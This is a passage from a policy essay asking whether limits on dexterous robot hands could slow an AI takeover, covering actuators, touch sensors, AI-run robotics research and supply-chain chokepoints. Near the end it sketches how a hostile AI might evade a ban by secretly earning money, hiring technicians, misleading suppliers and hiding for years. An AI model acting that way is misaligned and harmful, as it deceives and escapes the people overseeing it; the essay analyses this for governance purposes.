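Direct drive, which has no gearbox, removes both problems but makes the finger weaker. The imaginary finger can push with only 0.06 newtons, roughly the weight of a six-gram coin. More current would increase the force, but heat in the motor's windings rises with the square of the current. To match the 100:1 finger with a 10:1 gearbox, the same motor would need ten times the current and produce 100 times the heat. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* lists this among the general limits of electric actuators, which are weak for their weight and get worse as they shrink.

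"Quasi-direct drive" actuators are a good compromise for legged robots. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains, Sangbae Kim of MIT developed these actuators, which give way under an unexpected impact instead of breaking. Their current also tracks the force closely enough that the motor can double as a force sensor. But they combine a low gear ratio with a strong motor, which fits in a thigh but not in a finger, and a forearm that has to hold 16 such motors has little room for them.

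A robot can also avoid damage by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compared this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do quite precisely at low speed. According to Quanta Magazine, this is partly why Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, moves gracefully when it touches only the floor but very slowly when it picks up car parts.

### Touch and skin

Human hands sense touch much better than robotic hands do. Brooks cites research from 1979 that found about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. The four types of receptor differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Together they detect pressure, stretching of the skin and the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip.

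In an experiment by Roland Johansson of Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took about four times as long, repeatedly failing to pick up a match and then fumbling to turn it the right way round. She still had her eyesight, the feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice.

Robot hands have far fewer sensors than human hands. Inference Magazine mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, with 94. Jenny Read (2024), who directs a robotics programme at the British government research funder ARIA, estimates in *Robotic Dexterity* that people control the arm and hand with about ten sensors for every muscle or muscle group they can move independently. For robots, the ratio is closer to two sensors per actuator.

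Adding thousands of sensors is hard because each one needs a connection. The roboticist Matei Ciocarlie told Smithsonian Magazine that engineers don't really know how to build sensors like those in a fingertip, and would struggle to wire them up and get the information out even if they did. Robonaut 2 has only 50 sensors in its hand and forearm, but it already needs small converters inside the fingers to combine their signals onto a few wires.

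The skin also has to spread the load, grip by friction and bend around an object's edges. Robonaut's designers found that the hand needed soft gloves to hold things stably. But soft materials tear, and any sensors inside them have to survive constant squeezing. ARIA is funding several attempts at better skin, including a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. Inference Magazine expects AI to help lay out such sensors, but doubts that a simulation can fully replace a month of hard use.

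### Strength, durability and price

| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Load | About 20 kg for an average man | Over 9 kg (Robonaut 2), 4 kg (Shadow) |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | 17 and 94 sensors in two recent hands |
| Durability | Decades, with self-repair | Over a million cycles for Robonaut 2's tendons in tests |
| Price | | Up to $200,000 on average for a whole humanoid in 2024 |

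The loads come from the newsletter Construction Physics, which Inference Magazine quotes. Robonaut's designers gave the same figure of just over 9 kg. The comparison slightly understates the robots' strength, since 20 kg is what a man can manage when he tries, while a payload is what a machine should carry routinely. Robonaut 2 is also old. It went to the International Space Station in 2011, so its payload is little evidence of what the strongest hands of 2026 can carry.

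*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* names dexterous hands, strong actuators and force sensors among the parts that make humanoids expensive. Durability may be a bigger problem than price, though. A hand that needs new tendons every few months also needs a technician, and unless a robot can do that job, the AI system still depends on people.

### Control software and its training data

For decades, engineers worked out each grasp from the physics. One classic method, which is over 40 years old, makes an arm behave as if an imaginary spring and shock absorber connected it to its target:

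F = k(x₀ − x) − bv

Here F is the force the robot applies, x₀ is the target position, x is the actual position, v is the speed, k is the stiffness of the spring and b is the strength of the shock absorber. Suppose a robot is writing on a whiteboard and its target is one centimetre behind the surface. If k is 100 newtons per metre, the pen presses gently, with 1 newton, but if k is 10,000, it presses with 100 newtons and ruins the tip. The method works well, but somebody has to choose the right stiffness for each direction and task. Scott Kuindersma, who worked on Atlas at Boston Dynamics for years, told Quanta Magazine that choosing it takes a lot of knowledge about the robot and its surroundings.

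Newer systems learn from examples instead. A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on varied data to control robots across many tasks. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes one popular method. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, and reassign the rarest words in its vocabulary to stand for movements. They then train it on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, until it produces similar movements when given a similar picture and instruction.

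These models mostly learn where to move, and learn about force only indirectly. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged this to Quanta Magazine but said her team had been surprised by how much the approach can do. It works best on tasks like folding towels, where small mistakes matter little. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, guessed from videos that such robots place their hands to within one to three centimetres. The people who steer the robots to record training examples usually can't feel what the robots touch, and can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, so the recordings don't contain finer skills for a model to copy.

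The recordings are also scarce. Meta trained a language model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets have about a million episodes, according to Stanford University. An episode is a recording of one attempt at a task, so it contains much more than a token does. But if each lasts 10 to 30 seconds, like the demonstrations Holson describes, a million of them add up to less than a year of continuous experience.

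Robots can practice much more cheaply in simulation, and this has worked very well for walking. For hands, the simulator has to model friction, squashing and slipping accurately, or the robot learns habits that fail on real objects.

### What robots could do by 2026

Demonstrations have improved a great deal. Atlas can move irregular objects from one bin to another while a person uses a hockey stick to interfere. Russ Tedrake's group has taught a robot to core an apple. The Physical AI Safety Institute reports that robots with dexterous hands have used scissors and prepared loose-leaf tea. It puts typical success rates for robot foundation models at around 80 to 90 percent in controlled tests.

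That is still far too low for maintenance work. A robot that completes each step of a ten-step repair with 85 percent reliability, and can't recover from mistakes, finishes the whole repair about 20 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would finish about 90 percent of the time. Real homes and factories are also less tidy than a test bench. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, another leading humanoid company, told Quanta Magazine that its robot still couldn't reliably handle every set of stairs or every doorway. Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved for Atlas either.

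Manipulation is harder with multi-fingered hands. In early 2025, researchers at Berkeley, NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin trained a humanoid's two hands in simulation and then tested them on real objects, as Jack Clark describes in *Import AI 406*. The robot succeeded in 62.3 percent of attempts at grasping an object and moving it to a target, 80 percent at lifting a box with both hands, and 52.5 percent at passing an object from one hand to the other. These results are well over a year old, and newer models would probably do better. The researchers complained about both their software and their hardware, and said the lack of reliable hands had held them back.

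### Bodies or brains

Brooks thinks robotic hands are held back by the lack of a sense of touch and of touch data to train on. Many companies hope to achieve dexterity by collecting many examples and training a network on them, the approach that produced speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a suitable form, using what they knew about human perception and language. Speech systems cut sound into short slices and separate the frequencies. Image networks look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, an idea that goes back to studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as tokens.

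Engineers could do this because people had long known how to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks therefore argues that when Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure train robots on videos of people's hands, the robots learn the movements but miss most of what guided them. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

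Language models are a decent counterexample, since they became fluent without the experience of the physical world that nearly everyone, including Brooks, had expected them to need. One of his readers suggested that enough video might similarly teach robots to use their hands, but also pointed out that there is no internet-sized collection of dexterity data. Robots might also make up for poor touch with senses people don't have. In her debate with Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier mentioned self-driving cars, which add lidar and radar to cameras that are worse than human eyes. When a reader proposed other sensors, Brooks answered that he wasn't arguing against them, only against relying on ordinary cameras alone, which is a much narrower claim than the title of his essay. He also has a financial interest in the question, though that doesn't make him wrong: he runs a company that sells wheeled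 warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

Tedrake, who is also at MIT, takes nearly the opposite view. "The hardware is exceptional, and if you're blaming [it], you're making excuses," he told Quanta Magazine. His evidence is that the same robot becomes far more capable when a person controls it remotely. If a person can do a task with that hardware, the hardware can't be what stops the software from doing it.

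Read had already objected to this reasoning in 2024. She argues that human brains are extraordinarily good at working around bad equipment, so a person's success doesn't show that the equipment is suitable. It may be much cheaper to build a better hand than a computer that can compensate for a poor one. She expects new AI methods to improve robots a lot before hardware limits further progress on work that needs fine control, high force or long hours.

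Read's objection is convincing as advice to a company that wants affordable robots, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about a takeover, because that scenario already assumes an AI system at least as adaptable as a person. A reader of Inference Magazine argued similarly that people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, so any AI worthy of the phrase "intelligence explosion" should be able to as well. Such an AI wouldn't have to wait for better hands before doing useful physical work. The match experiment supports both sides, since a person with a fully capable brain became four times slower after losing touch at the fingertips but still lit the match.

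Cotra thinks control is the bigger bottleneck and cites self-driving cars as a precedent, since their bodies were ready long before their software. But she is less sure about hands. In the debate, she wanted to know whether somebody could build a great robot hand for $100 million, and whether none exists because nobody knows how to make one or because it wouldn't be profitable, but no one there could answer.

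The research organisation Epoch AI has evidence that a shortage of computing power is not what holds robotic hands back. It found that the largest models for robotic manipulation are typically trained with about 1 percent of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields, and some of the best-known use much less. By its figures, training NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 took 5.8 × 10²³ operations in June 2025, about a thousandth of what xAI's language model Grok 4 took a month later.

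Robotics companies could afford more computing than this. The Physical AI Safety Institute counts over $18.7 billion in investment in companies that build robot foundation models and humanoids. If ten times as much computing would give them a dexterous robot, one of them would presumably have bought it. The most likely reason they haven't is that they don't have enough good data to train on. But Epoch AI's figures stop in mid-2025, and we can't use them to tell a shortage of data from a shortage of good hands, because a hand without touch sensors can't record touch.

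Most of the roboticists who spoke to Quanta Magazine want a mix of better hardware and software, though they disagree about the software. Tedrake favours very large datasets and models. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the current type of robot foundation model is "doomed to fail" and wants one that learns force and acceleration from the start. None of the roboticists thought robots would need artificial muscles, which ARIA is paying several groups to develop.

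Given the evidence from remote control, robots' bodies are probably not the main obstacle to simple work today. They seem to be a bigger obstacle to replacing a skilled mechanic, who works quickly, by feel and for years.

### What this means for a restriction

If robots' bodies are the obstacle, restricting the development of hands could hold robots back for a long time. Better hands need new sensors, materials and actuators, and developers have to build and wear out many prototypes. A government could try to control some of that work, although suppliers and open designs make that harder.

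If control is the obstacle, general progress in AI may remove it even under a freeze on hand design, because each better model would make the hands already on sale more useful. The restriction would then have to cap the number of robots, including mediocre ones.

Robotic hands are also held back by a shortage of data, which a restriction could partly prolong. Robots in daily use produce recordings that train better robots, so a cap on their number would slow learning too. It would especially limit touch data. Agrawal's group at MIT collects such data with a glove that has a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot fingers copy the wearer's and record what they touch, while the wearer can feel the forces on their joints. Each person collecting data this way needs a robot hand, and a restriction could limit the supply of those hands. It could do little to limit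 video, which needs only a camera and a person doing chores. If Brooks is right that video isn't enough, a restriction has a much better chance of working.

Even then, an AI system might not need good hands. Lee stresses how poor robotic hands are, but he said in the debate that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks. People might have to redesign machines for them, for example by adding bigger knobs.

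Some warehouse robots already work without fingers. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction-cup grippers developed together, because a suction cup picks up a soft package faster than any other robot hand can. Apptronik, a humanoid company, similarly swaps its robot's hands to suit the job, and some are simple hooks. Brooks expects many of the "humanoids" of the next 15 years to have wheels and two-fingered grippers.

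Low speed needn't be a serious handicap either. A robot that works around the clock at a third of human speed does as much in a week as a person does in 56 hours, before subtracting time for charging and repairs. Data centres and factories are also easier to redesign than homes, since one owner controls the building and buys the same equipment thousands of times. A robot would need far less dexterity to replace servers in a rack with large handles and self-aligning plugs.

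Old mines, power lines and pipes would be much harder to convert for clumsy robots, and the work would take dexterous hands. But people would probably do that work willingly, years before any takeover, because it would save their employers money. A rule that restricted only dexterous robotic hands would leave both the redesign and the clumsy robots legal.

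## Whether AI systems could continue the research themselves

If a ban stopped roboticists from developing dexterous hands, AI systems might continue the research. A capable system could design the hands and train their controllers, the software that moves the joints. Most of this work happens on computers, and a data centre simulating a robot hand looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. People who want a ban because of AI risk would find this objection hard to dismiss, since they already expect AI systems to outdo human researchers.

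To build a better robot hand, researchers design one, model it in a simulator, train a controller for it, make the parts, test the hand on real objects and record data, then revise the design and repeat the process. The first three steps need only computers. Making the parts, testing the hand and recording the data also require physical equipment and, for now, people.

### Design

AI systems can already do most of the engineering work of designing a robotic hand, at least in simulation. In *Task2Hand*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent (an AI system that writes programs, runs them and fixes its mistakes) design a hand that could turn an object in its grip in both directions. A person told the agent what the hand had to do, and the agent wrote every model, test and training script.

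Each candidate hand went through seven checks, starting with less demanding ones. Early checks included tests for parts that collided and for grips that failed when the object was nudged. Later checks tested whether the hand could turn the object in both directions and whether a controller could learn the task. After a failure, the agent changed one group of features, such as the shape of the fingertips, and repeated the less demanding checks.

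After 74 revisions, the agent had a four-fingered hand with 16 driven joints. In simulation, this hand brought a hexagonal prism to within five degrees of the target position in 45.6 percent of attempts, compared with 37.3 percent for the LEAP hand, a low-cost research hand that also has 16 driven joints. With a cylinder, the figures were 70.8 and 51.6 percent. The comparison is biased towards the new hand, because the agent made all 74 revisions for this one task and nobody had adapted the LEAP hand to it.

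People still helped with the design. When the agent got stuck or faced a trade-off, it offered a person up to three options and waited for a decision. Starting from nothing and without that help, it produced a hand that could hold an object, but so did five out of six runs of a plain random search. None of these hands scored above 6 percent at turning the object one way, and all scored about zero at turning it the other way. People spent few hours helping, so a somewhat better model might be able to replace them.

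The new hand is also a rearrangement of familiar parts. The simulator left out manufacturing errors, slack in the mechanism, stretching cables and overheating motors, which cause much of the trouble with real hands. Wang and colleagues name hardware tests as the next step. *Lang2Morph* (2025) covers an earlier stage of the same work, in which a language model turns a written task description into the shape of a hand.

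### Simulation and training

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out movements, usually in simulation, and gradually favours the ones that raise its score. Somebody has to write the reward function that calculates the score, and a carelessly written one teaches the wrong behaviour. A reward for keeping the fingers close to a pen might produce a hand that hovers over the pen forever.

Language models started doing this job several years ago. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents that work on physical systems, traces the method to systems such as Eureka, published in 2024. In Eureka, a language model wrote reward functions for tasks that included dexterous manipulation, trained a controller with each function and used the results to write better ones. DrEureka, from the same year, also chose how much the simulator should vary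 physical properties such as friction, so that the controller would work on a real robot. Both systems did all their revising in simulation.

The language model's share of such work is already cheap. A full run of Eurekaverse, a related system that writes training terrain for robots, costs about $15 in language-model fees and then takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors. A smarter AI system would still have to wait for the training to finish, unless it had more chips or found a way to use fewer runs. But a law about robot hands would not slow this step much, because the same chips have many other uses.

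### Making the parts

Simple robot hands can be made quickly. In *House of Dextra*, Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025) designed, built and ran a new one in under 24 hours. A search algorithm, without a language model, combined standard pieces into 40 designs in each of 50 rounds. A controller already trained on thousands of different simulated hands tested each design. The team then printed the parts for the best designs and fitted them with off-the-shelf motors.

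The best hand had three fingers. Without a camera or sense of touch, it could turn 15 of 17 unfamiliar objects, while a hand with a human-like layout could turn three. The team has published the designs for anyone to use, and a rule about human-like hands might not cover the three-fingered one.

But this hand does little except turn objects. Hands that can feel and that last for years need new skins, sensors and actuators, and developing these is largely materials research. Inference Magazine argues that AI would be very useful for discovering materials and modelling how they behave, but that the models depend on data from real experiments. It expects building prototypes to become the limit on progress once AI has sped up everything else.

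To do those experiments without people, an AI system would need fairly dexterous robots, which are what the research is supposed to produce. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) gives an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument in use, only a few hundred of which have automated versions. An automated centrifuge costs about $80,000, compared with $2,000 for an ordinary one. Michelle Lee's company, Medra, therefore teaches standard industrial arms to use the ordinary instruments. She told the magazine she would switch to humanoids in three years, which the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg called "science fiction". Lee then said full human dexterity would take more like five to ten years.

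A lot of laboratory work may not need full dexterity, however. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who had estimated how imprecise today's robots are, listed tasks he thought current methods couldn't do, including spreading peanut butter, turning a sock inside out and peeling an orange. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do some of them. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot foundation models, claimed to have done them all within three months, using ordinary cameras and two-fingered grippers. If robots can do that, they can probably do a fair number of laboratory chores too. An AI system could also employ technicians, as laboratories do now.

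### Testing on real robots

AI systems have quickly become much better at operating real robots. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had eight of its researchers program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. None was a robotics expert. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team that couldn't. Claude by itself failed at the first step, connecting to the robot.

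In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks less than a year later with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. The four tasks that both human teams had finished took the team without Claude 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181 minutes, and the new model under ten minutes. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

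The model got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards home, but still couldn't control the push well enough to fetch it. The tasks it completed mostly involved connecting sensors and writing ordinary programs, and none required it to develop low-level control of the robot's joints. Even so, Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics. Ilie and colleagues attribute the gain to general progress in language models, which a ban on robotics research would not have affected.

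Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, went further and let coding agents run a whole research programme on eight workstations, each with two robot arms. People first helped set up each task, supplying a few minutes of examples of success and failure that the agents used to write software that could recognise success. The agents also wrote software to put the objects back after each attempt. They then worked by themselves, reading research papers, changing the training code, running the robots, studying the recordings and copying good ideas from one another.

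The agents reached a 99 percent success rate on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie, but a robot could try up to eight times before the team counted a failure. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded 44 percent of the time on each would still reach 99 percent overall. They weren't independent, because the robot could react to its last mistake, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is itself a useful skill. But the 99 percent figure is weak evidence of how precise a single movement was.

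All three AI agents that the team compared learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed with a real block. In another task, the robots had to seat a GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on, in its socket on a motherboard. Agents did well when they started with notes from the pin task. Seating a GPU is a small part of the server maintenance that people do for AI systems today.

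Agents need much less time on the robot if they practise in simulation first. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), an agent built a rough simulation from a picture of the workspace. It invented tasks that exposed weaknesses in its own control software, fixed those weaknesses, and only then got ten minutes on the real robot for each task. After each real attempt, the agent corrected the simulator where necessary and used it to compare several possible repairs before choosing what to try next. The robot succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, which involved folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates, while the best competing method succeeded in three.

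A person's help can also save robot time. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), the agent could request demonstrations while developing its programs, and the finished programs then ran without a person or an agent. The paper reports 221 successes in 240 trials across eight real tasks, some of which required two arms.

The robots in ENPIRE and SimEX had grippers, so these experiments do not show that agents can run a similar programme on hands with many fingers, which are harder to simulate and break more often.

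An agent that works unsupervised also has to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and it often can't. Li and colleagues cite a test in which 13 AI systems watched robots and judged whether the robots had completed their tasks. The best system had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. An agent that learned from the best system's judgments would keep some bad ideas and discard some good ones.

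Starting again after a failure is another problem. In a simulated test that the survey describes, GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, solved 28 percent of robot tasks using only the robot's sensors. It solved 53 percent when it could return to saved points in the simulation any number of times. A real laboratory can't be reset this way, so if the robot drops a glass, somebody has to sweep up and fetch another.

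People collect and review most of the data. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, list other jobs that humans still largely do, such as diagnosing unfamiliar failures, designing the training process and deciding which changes to keep. In the research they surveyed, they found no convincing case of a robot using physical experience to improve both its skills and its way of improving, so that each round of improvement works better than the last. AI-run robotics research can speed up as language models improve, but there is no good evidence that it speeds itself up.

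### Research outside robotics

AI systems do better at research when a computer can check the results, so mathematics and AI research are good places to look for the upper end of what they can do. Anthropic says that Claude, working largely by itself for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had proved the theorem decades earlier, so the task was to write a known result in a form a computer could check. Anthropic also had Claude train models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, and says the models improved on the target tests for all ten without becoming less capable. In both cases, people set the goal and a computer could measure progress.

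Some software agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score better in automated tests. According to Zhou and colleagues, most such systems get better at their tasks but keep the same method of finding and choosing changes, which limits how much they can gain. Few systems change that method, and even fewer have been shown to produce better improvements with the new method than with the old one.

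It is harder to check whether a goal is good than whether it has been reached. The agent that designed the robot hand could build and test one candidate after another, but it needed a person to choose a direction when it got stuck. An AI system that could do the engineering but had poor research judgement would still be valuable to a company with a few good roboticists, but it would be less useful for replacing all of them after a ban.

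### The limit set by physical work

Even if AI systems overcame this obstacle and did all the thinking, the physical work would still limit the speed of the research. A short formula gives the limit.

Let the physical share, p, be the fraction of a research project's time that goes to building, testing and collecting data in the physical world. The rest, 1 − p, is thinking work, which here includes programming and simulation. If AI makes the thinking work c times faster, it takes (1 − p)/c of the original time, while the physical work still takes p. The research speed-up, s, is how many times faster the whole project runs:

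s = 1 / ((1 − p)/c + p)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The values below are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or c for research on dexterous hands.

| Physical share (p) | c = 3 | c = 10 | c = 100 | Highest possible s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
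| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

With p = 0.4 and c = 10, a ten-year project takes 4.6 years. The six years of thinking shrink to about seven months, but the four years of physical work remain. However fast the thinking becomes, s can't exceed 1/p, or 2.5 here. Raising c from 10 to 100 only shortens the project from 4.6 years to about 4.1, so beyond a certain point a more intelligent AI system doesn't finish much sooner unless it also finds a way to do less physical work.

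Fay and colleagues recorded how long each step of making their hand took, which gives one real figure for p. Printing took 12 hours, the search algorithm about 6.5, assembly 0.8, and getting the hand to work outside the simulator 2. Printing and assembly make up 60 percent of the total, or 70 percent with the last step included. That would keep s below 1.7 however good the AI was. But these times cover one run of a finished process and leave out the months of thought that must have gone into developing it. They also include hours when the printer ran unattended. For a whole research project, p is probably lower.

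The formula also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the physical work, which is too pessimistic because a laboratory can buy more robots. In the ENPIRE experiments, going from one robot to eight cut the time for the block-pushing task from about five hours to two. The gain was much smaller than the eightfold increase in robots, partly because the agents spent more of their time reading each other's work while the robots stood idle. If physical work in general ran 2.5 times faster, the p in the denominator would become p/2.5, and s would rise from 2.2 to about 4.5 in the example above.

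More robots don't make a slow test finish sooner. A tendon like Robonaut 2's can take months to wear out at a normal pace. An engineer can run the test faster, but the tendon may then heat up in a way it wouldn't in normal use. A laboratory can test 50 materials side by side, but it can't use the results to choose the next 50 until the tests have finished.

A very good researcher might also need fewer experiments. Some evidence on this comes from SlowLab, a simulated greenhouse in which an agent has one year to find the best climate for the plants. Li and colleagues report that three low-cost language models did worse than a standard optimisation method. The models planted everything in two batches, so nothing they measured during the season affected what they planted. A stronger model might plan better.

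### What a law could still reach

Better simulation is the most promising way to shrink p, and the best argument against expecting physical work to hold AI back. The simulator in SimEX was crude, especially for towels, but it still cut the robot time to ten minutes. But a simulator can only include physics that somebody has measured. Engineers know a lot about rigid arms and plates but much less about how a new rubber skin will grip a wet bolt after six months of use. An AI system would have to run experiments to find out.

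So p will probably fall first for control software and last for skins, tendons and touch sensors. If Tedrake and Cotra are right that control is the main problem, AI systems could do most of the important research by computer.

The defender of a ban can also point out that AI systems need people, parts and premises, all of which the law can regulate. A reader of Inference Magazine similarly argued that superintelligent AI would at first need people to "move molecules around" to do research and build factories. The reader expected a substantial delay before this work could continue without people.

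Faster thinking makes control over physical work more important. In the ten-year example, physical work takes up 40 percent of the time before AI speeds up the thinking and 87 percent afterwards. A licensing rule that doubled the time for physical work would add four years in either case, but it would lengthen the original project by 40 percent and nearly double the length of the faster one.

The physical part of robotics research can be small. A 3D printer, a box of motors and one robot arm fit in a garage, and the companies that sell them have many customers with legitimate uses. An inspector would have a hard time finding a project that needed only a few hours on a robot each week. Durability tests and mass production are much easier to see. A restriction might therefore fail to prevent a prototype but still delay the factory needed to build a million of them.

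To do this work secretly, an AI system would have to earn money, hire technicians, mislead suppliers and stay hidden for years. A system that can do all this may already be dangerous without robots, since the same abilities would help it attack computer networks or recruit people for something worse. The ban would then protect people against the last stage of the system's plan, after things had already gone badly wrong. It could still help by keeping the system dependent on human workers for longer, but nobody should count on it as the main defence.

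An AI system could also undermine a ban legally, if a company or government somewhere without one told it to develop robot hands. In Project Fetch, people with no background in robotics were about twice as fast with a model that is now more than a year old, which suggests how much AI could help. A country that once lacked the roboticists for a serious programme might now need only a few of them, plus a workshop and access to a good model. More countries could then ignore the ban, and the governments supporting it would have to persuade all of them not to.

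## Which parts of robot-hand technology could be controlled

Governments would have fewer countries to persuade if they controlled a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers make and that is hard to replace. AI chips are an unusually good chokepoint. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through chips because people can detect, withhold and count them, and because very few companies make them. Robot hands are also physical objects that customs officers can seize at a border, but in most other ways they are much harder to control than chips.

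### The four properties

Detectability is the easiest of the properties to see in practice. Developing a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, usually in a large data centre. One cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Its owner needs permits and a big grid connection, and satellites can photograph the site. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, the largest class, existed in 2023. They admit that a state could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing.

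A single robot hand would be hard to detect because it runs on tens of watts and fits in a rucksack. Mass production would be easier to detect, since a factory making a million hands a year with 16 motors each would need 16 million small motors. Even then, a government would probably notice only if motor makers had to report their customers.

Excludability means that an owner can keep other people from using something. Whoever has a chip can block everyone else's access to it, and most AI developers rent their chips from a cloud company that can cut them off. Nobody can cut people off from a published paper or program. Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A robot hand is partly excludable, because the maker can refuse to sell it, but after the sale the buyer can usually replace its electronics and run any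 software on it.

Chips are also easy to quantify. Engineers can measure a chip's operations per second, memory and the speed of its links to other chips. These quantities roughly add up, so twice as many chips provide about twice the computing power. Dexterity doesn't add up this way, because ten grippers that can't start a screw alone still can't do it together. Counting a hand's motors doesn't measure its dexterity either.

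Supply chain concentration makes the other three properties more useful. TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could make, and that had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the graphics chips in data centres. A government that could influence these three companies could influence nearly everyone's supply of advanced chips.

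Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so a control on chips can miss a few hundred and still work. But a laboratory that wants to improve robot hands might need only five of them, so a control on hardware would slow mass production more than research.

### Motors, gears and screws

If robot hands have a chokepoint, it is probably in the parts. In February 2025, Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, told a congressional advisory commission that China still relied on Japan, Europe and the United States for its best actuators, motors and sensors (Cheung, 2025, *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Cheung recommended export controls on robotic actuators, AI chips and navigation sensors. Some of these dependencies have weakened since.

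Many robot fingers use coreless motors, whose windings spin without an iron core. This makes the rotor light, which helps a lot because the gears greatly magnify its inertia. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has 12 of these motors in each hand, according to *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, October 2025). Maxon of Switzerland, Faulhaber of Germany and the Swiss-American company Portescap together held over 70 percent of the world market. Chinese firms supplied more than half of China's market for robot motors, often at lower prices, but Cheung still listed advanced coreless motors among the things China had to import.

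Medical pumps and dental drills use these motors too, so an export ban would hurt many buyers outside robotics. A hand maker who lost access could switch to Chinese motors or to the bulkier servos that hobbyists use. Both are already on sale, although the finger would be thicker or weaker.

Until recently, the gearboxes looked like a better chokepoint. In a harmonic reducer, an oval part turns inside a thin, flexible gear and presses the gear's teeth into those of a rigid outer ring. If the flexible gear has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, a full turn of the oval part moves the output by two teeth, which is a 100:1 reduction. The mechanism also has almost no play. Robot arms, wrists and some fingers use these reducers.

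Cheung puts the Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems at about 85 percent of the world market in 2023 and its Chinese rival Leaderdrive at 15 percent, with smaller firms at 1 to 5 percent. These shares are only rough, since they come from different sources and add up to more than 100 percent. Leaderdrive has grown quickly. It shipped 500,000 units in 2025 and was aiming for 800,000 in 2026, according to Bamboo Works' *A deep dive into China's humanoid robot industry*, which calls the company Leader Harmonious Drive Systems.

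The market for reducers is also small. *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry estimates that value the Chinese market at about $570 million in 2025. An advanced chip factory costs many times that. A government determined to replace foreign reducers could subsidise the whole industry for years without much strain, so an export ban would probably set the country back by months, or perhaps by a few years for the most precise reducers.

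The machines that make the gearboxes are harder to replace. Robots often use a different type of gearbox, the RV reducer, in heavily loaded joints such as hips and shoulders. The chief scientist of a Chinese maker claimed that over 80 percent of RV reducers were made in China. But the factories imported about 90 percent of their equipment, mostly from Japan. Denying them new machine tools would slow their expansion, but the tools they already have would keep working.

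Planetary roller screws also depend on precise machining, with dozens of steps of cutting, heat treatment and grinding. They turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, using threaded rollers to spread the load. Humanoids use them mostly in the arms and legs, and aircraft and factory machines use similar screws. Cheung testified that Japanese and European firms had about 90 percent of the Chinese market for planetary roller screws in 2022.

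These screws are a poor target for a restriction on hands. Most robot fingers don't contain one, and a designer who can't buy a tiny screw can pull the finger with a cord instead. A shortage would slow the production of strong humanoid bodies more than the production of hands, and new suppliers would probably need several years to match the best screws.

### Magnets, touch sensors and onboard chips

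Nearly all compact robot motors contain neodymium magnets, and here it is other countries that depend on China, which leads world production and has already shown that it's willing to restrict exports. Cheung cites an estimate that one Optimus needs about 4.5 kg of high-performance magnets, so ten million would need 45,000 tonnes, about 70 percent of the high-performance magnets China produced in 2022.

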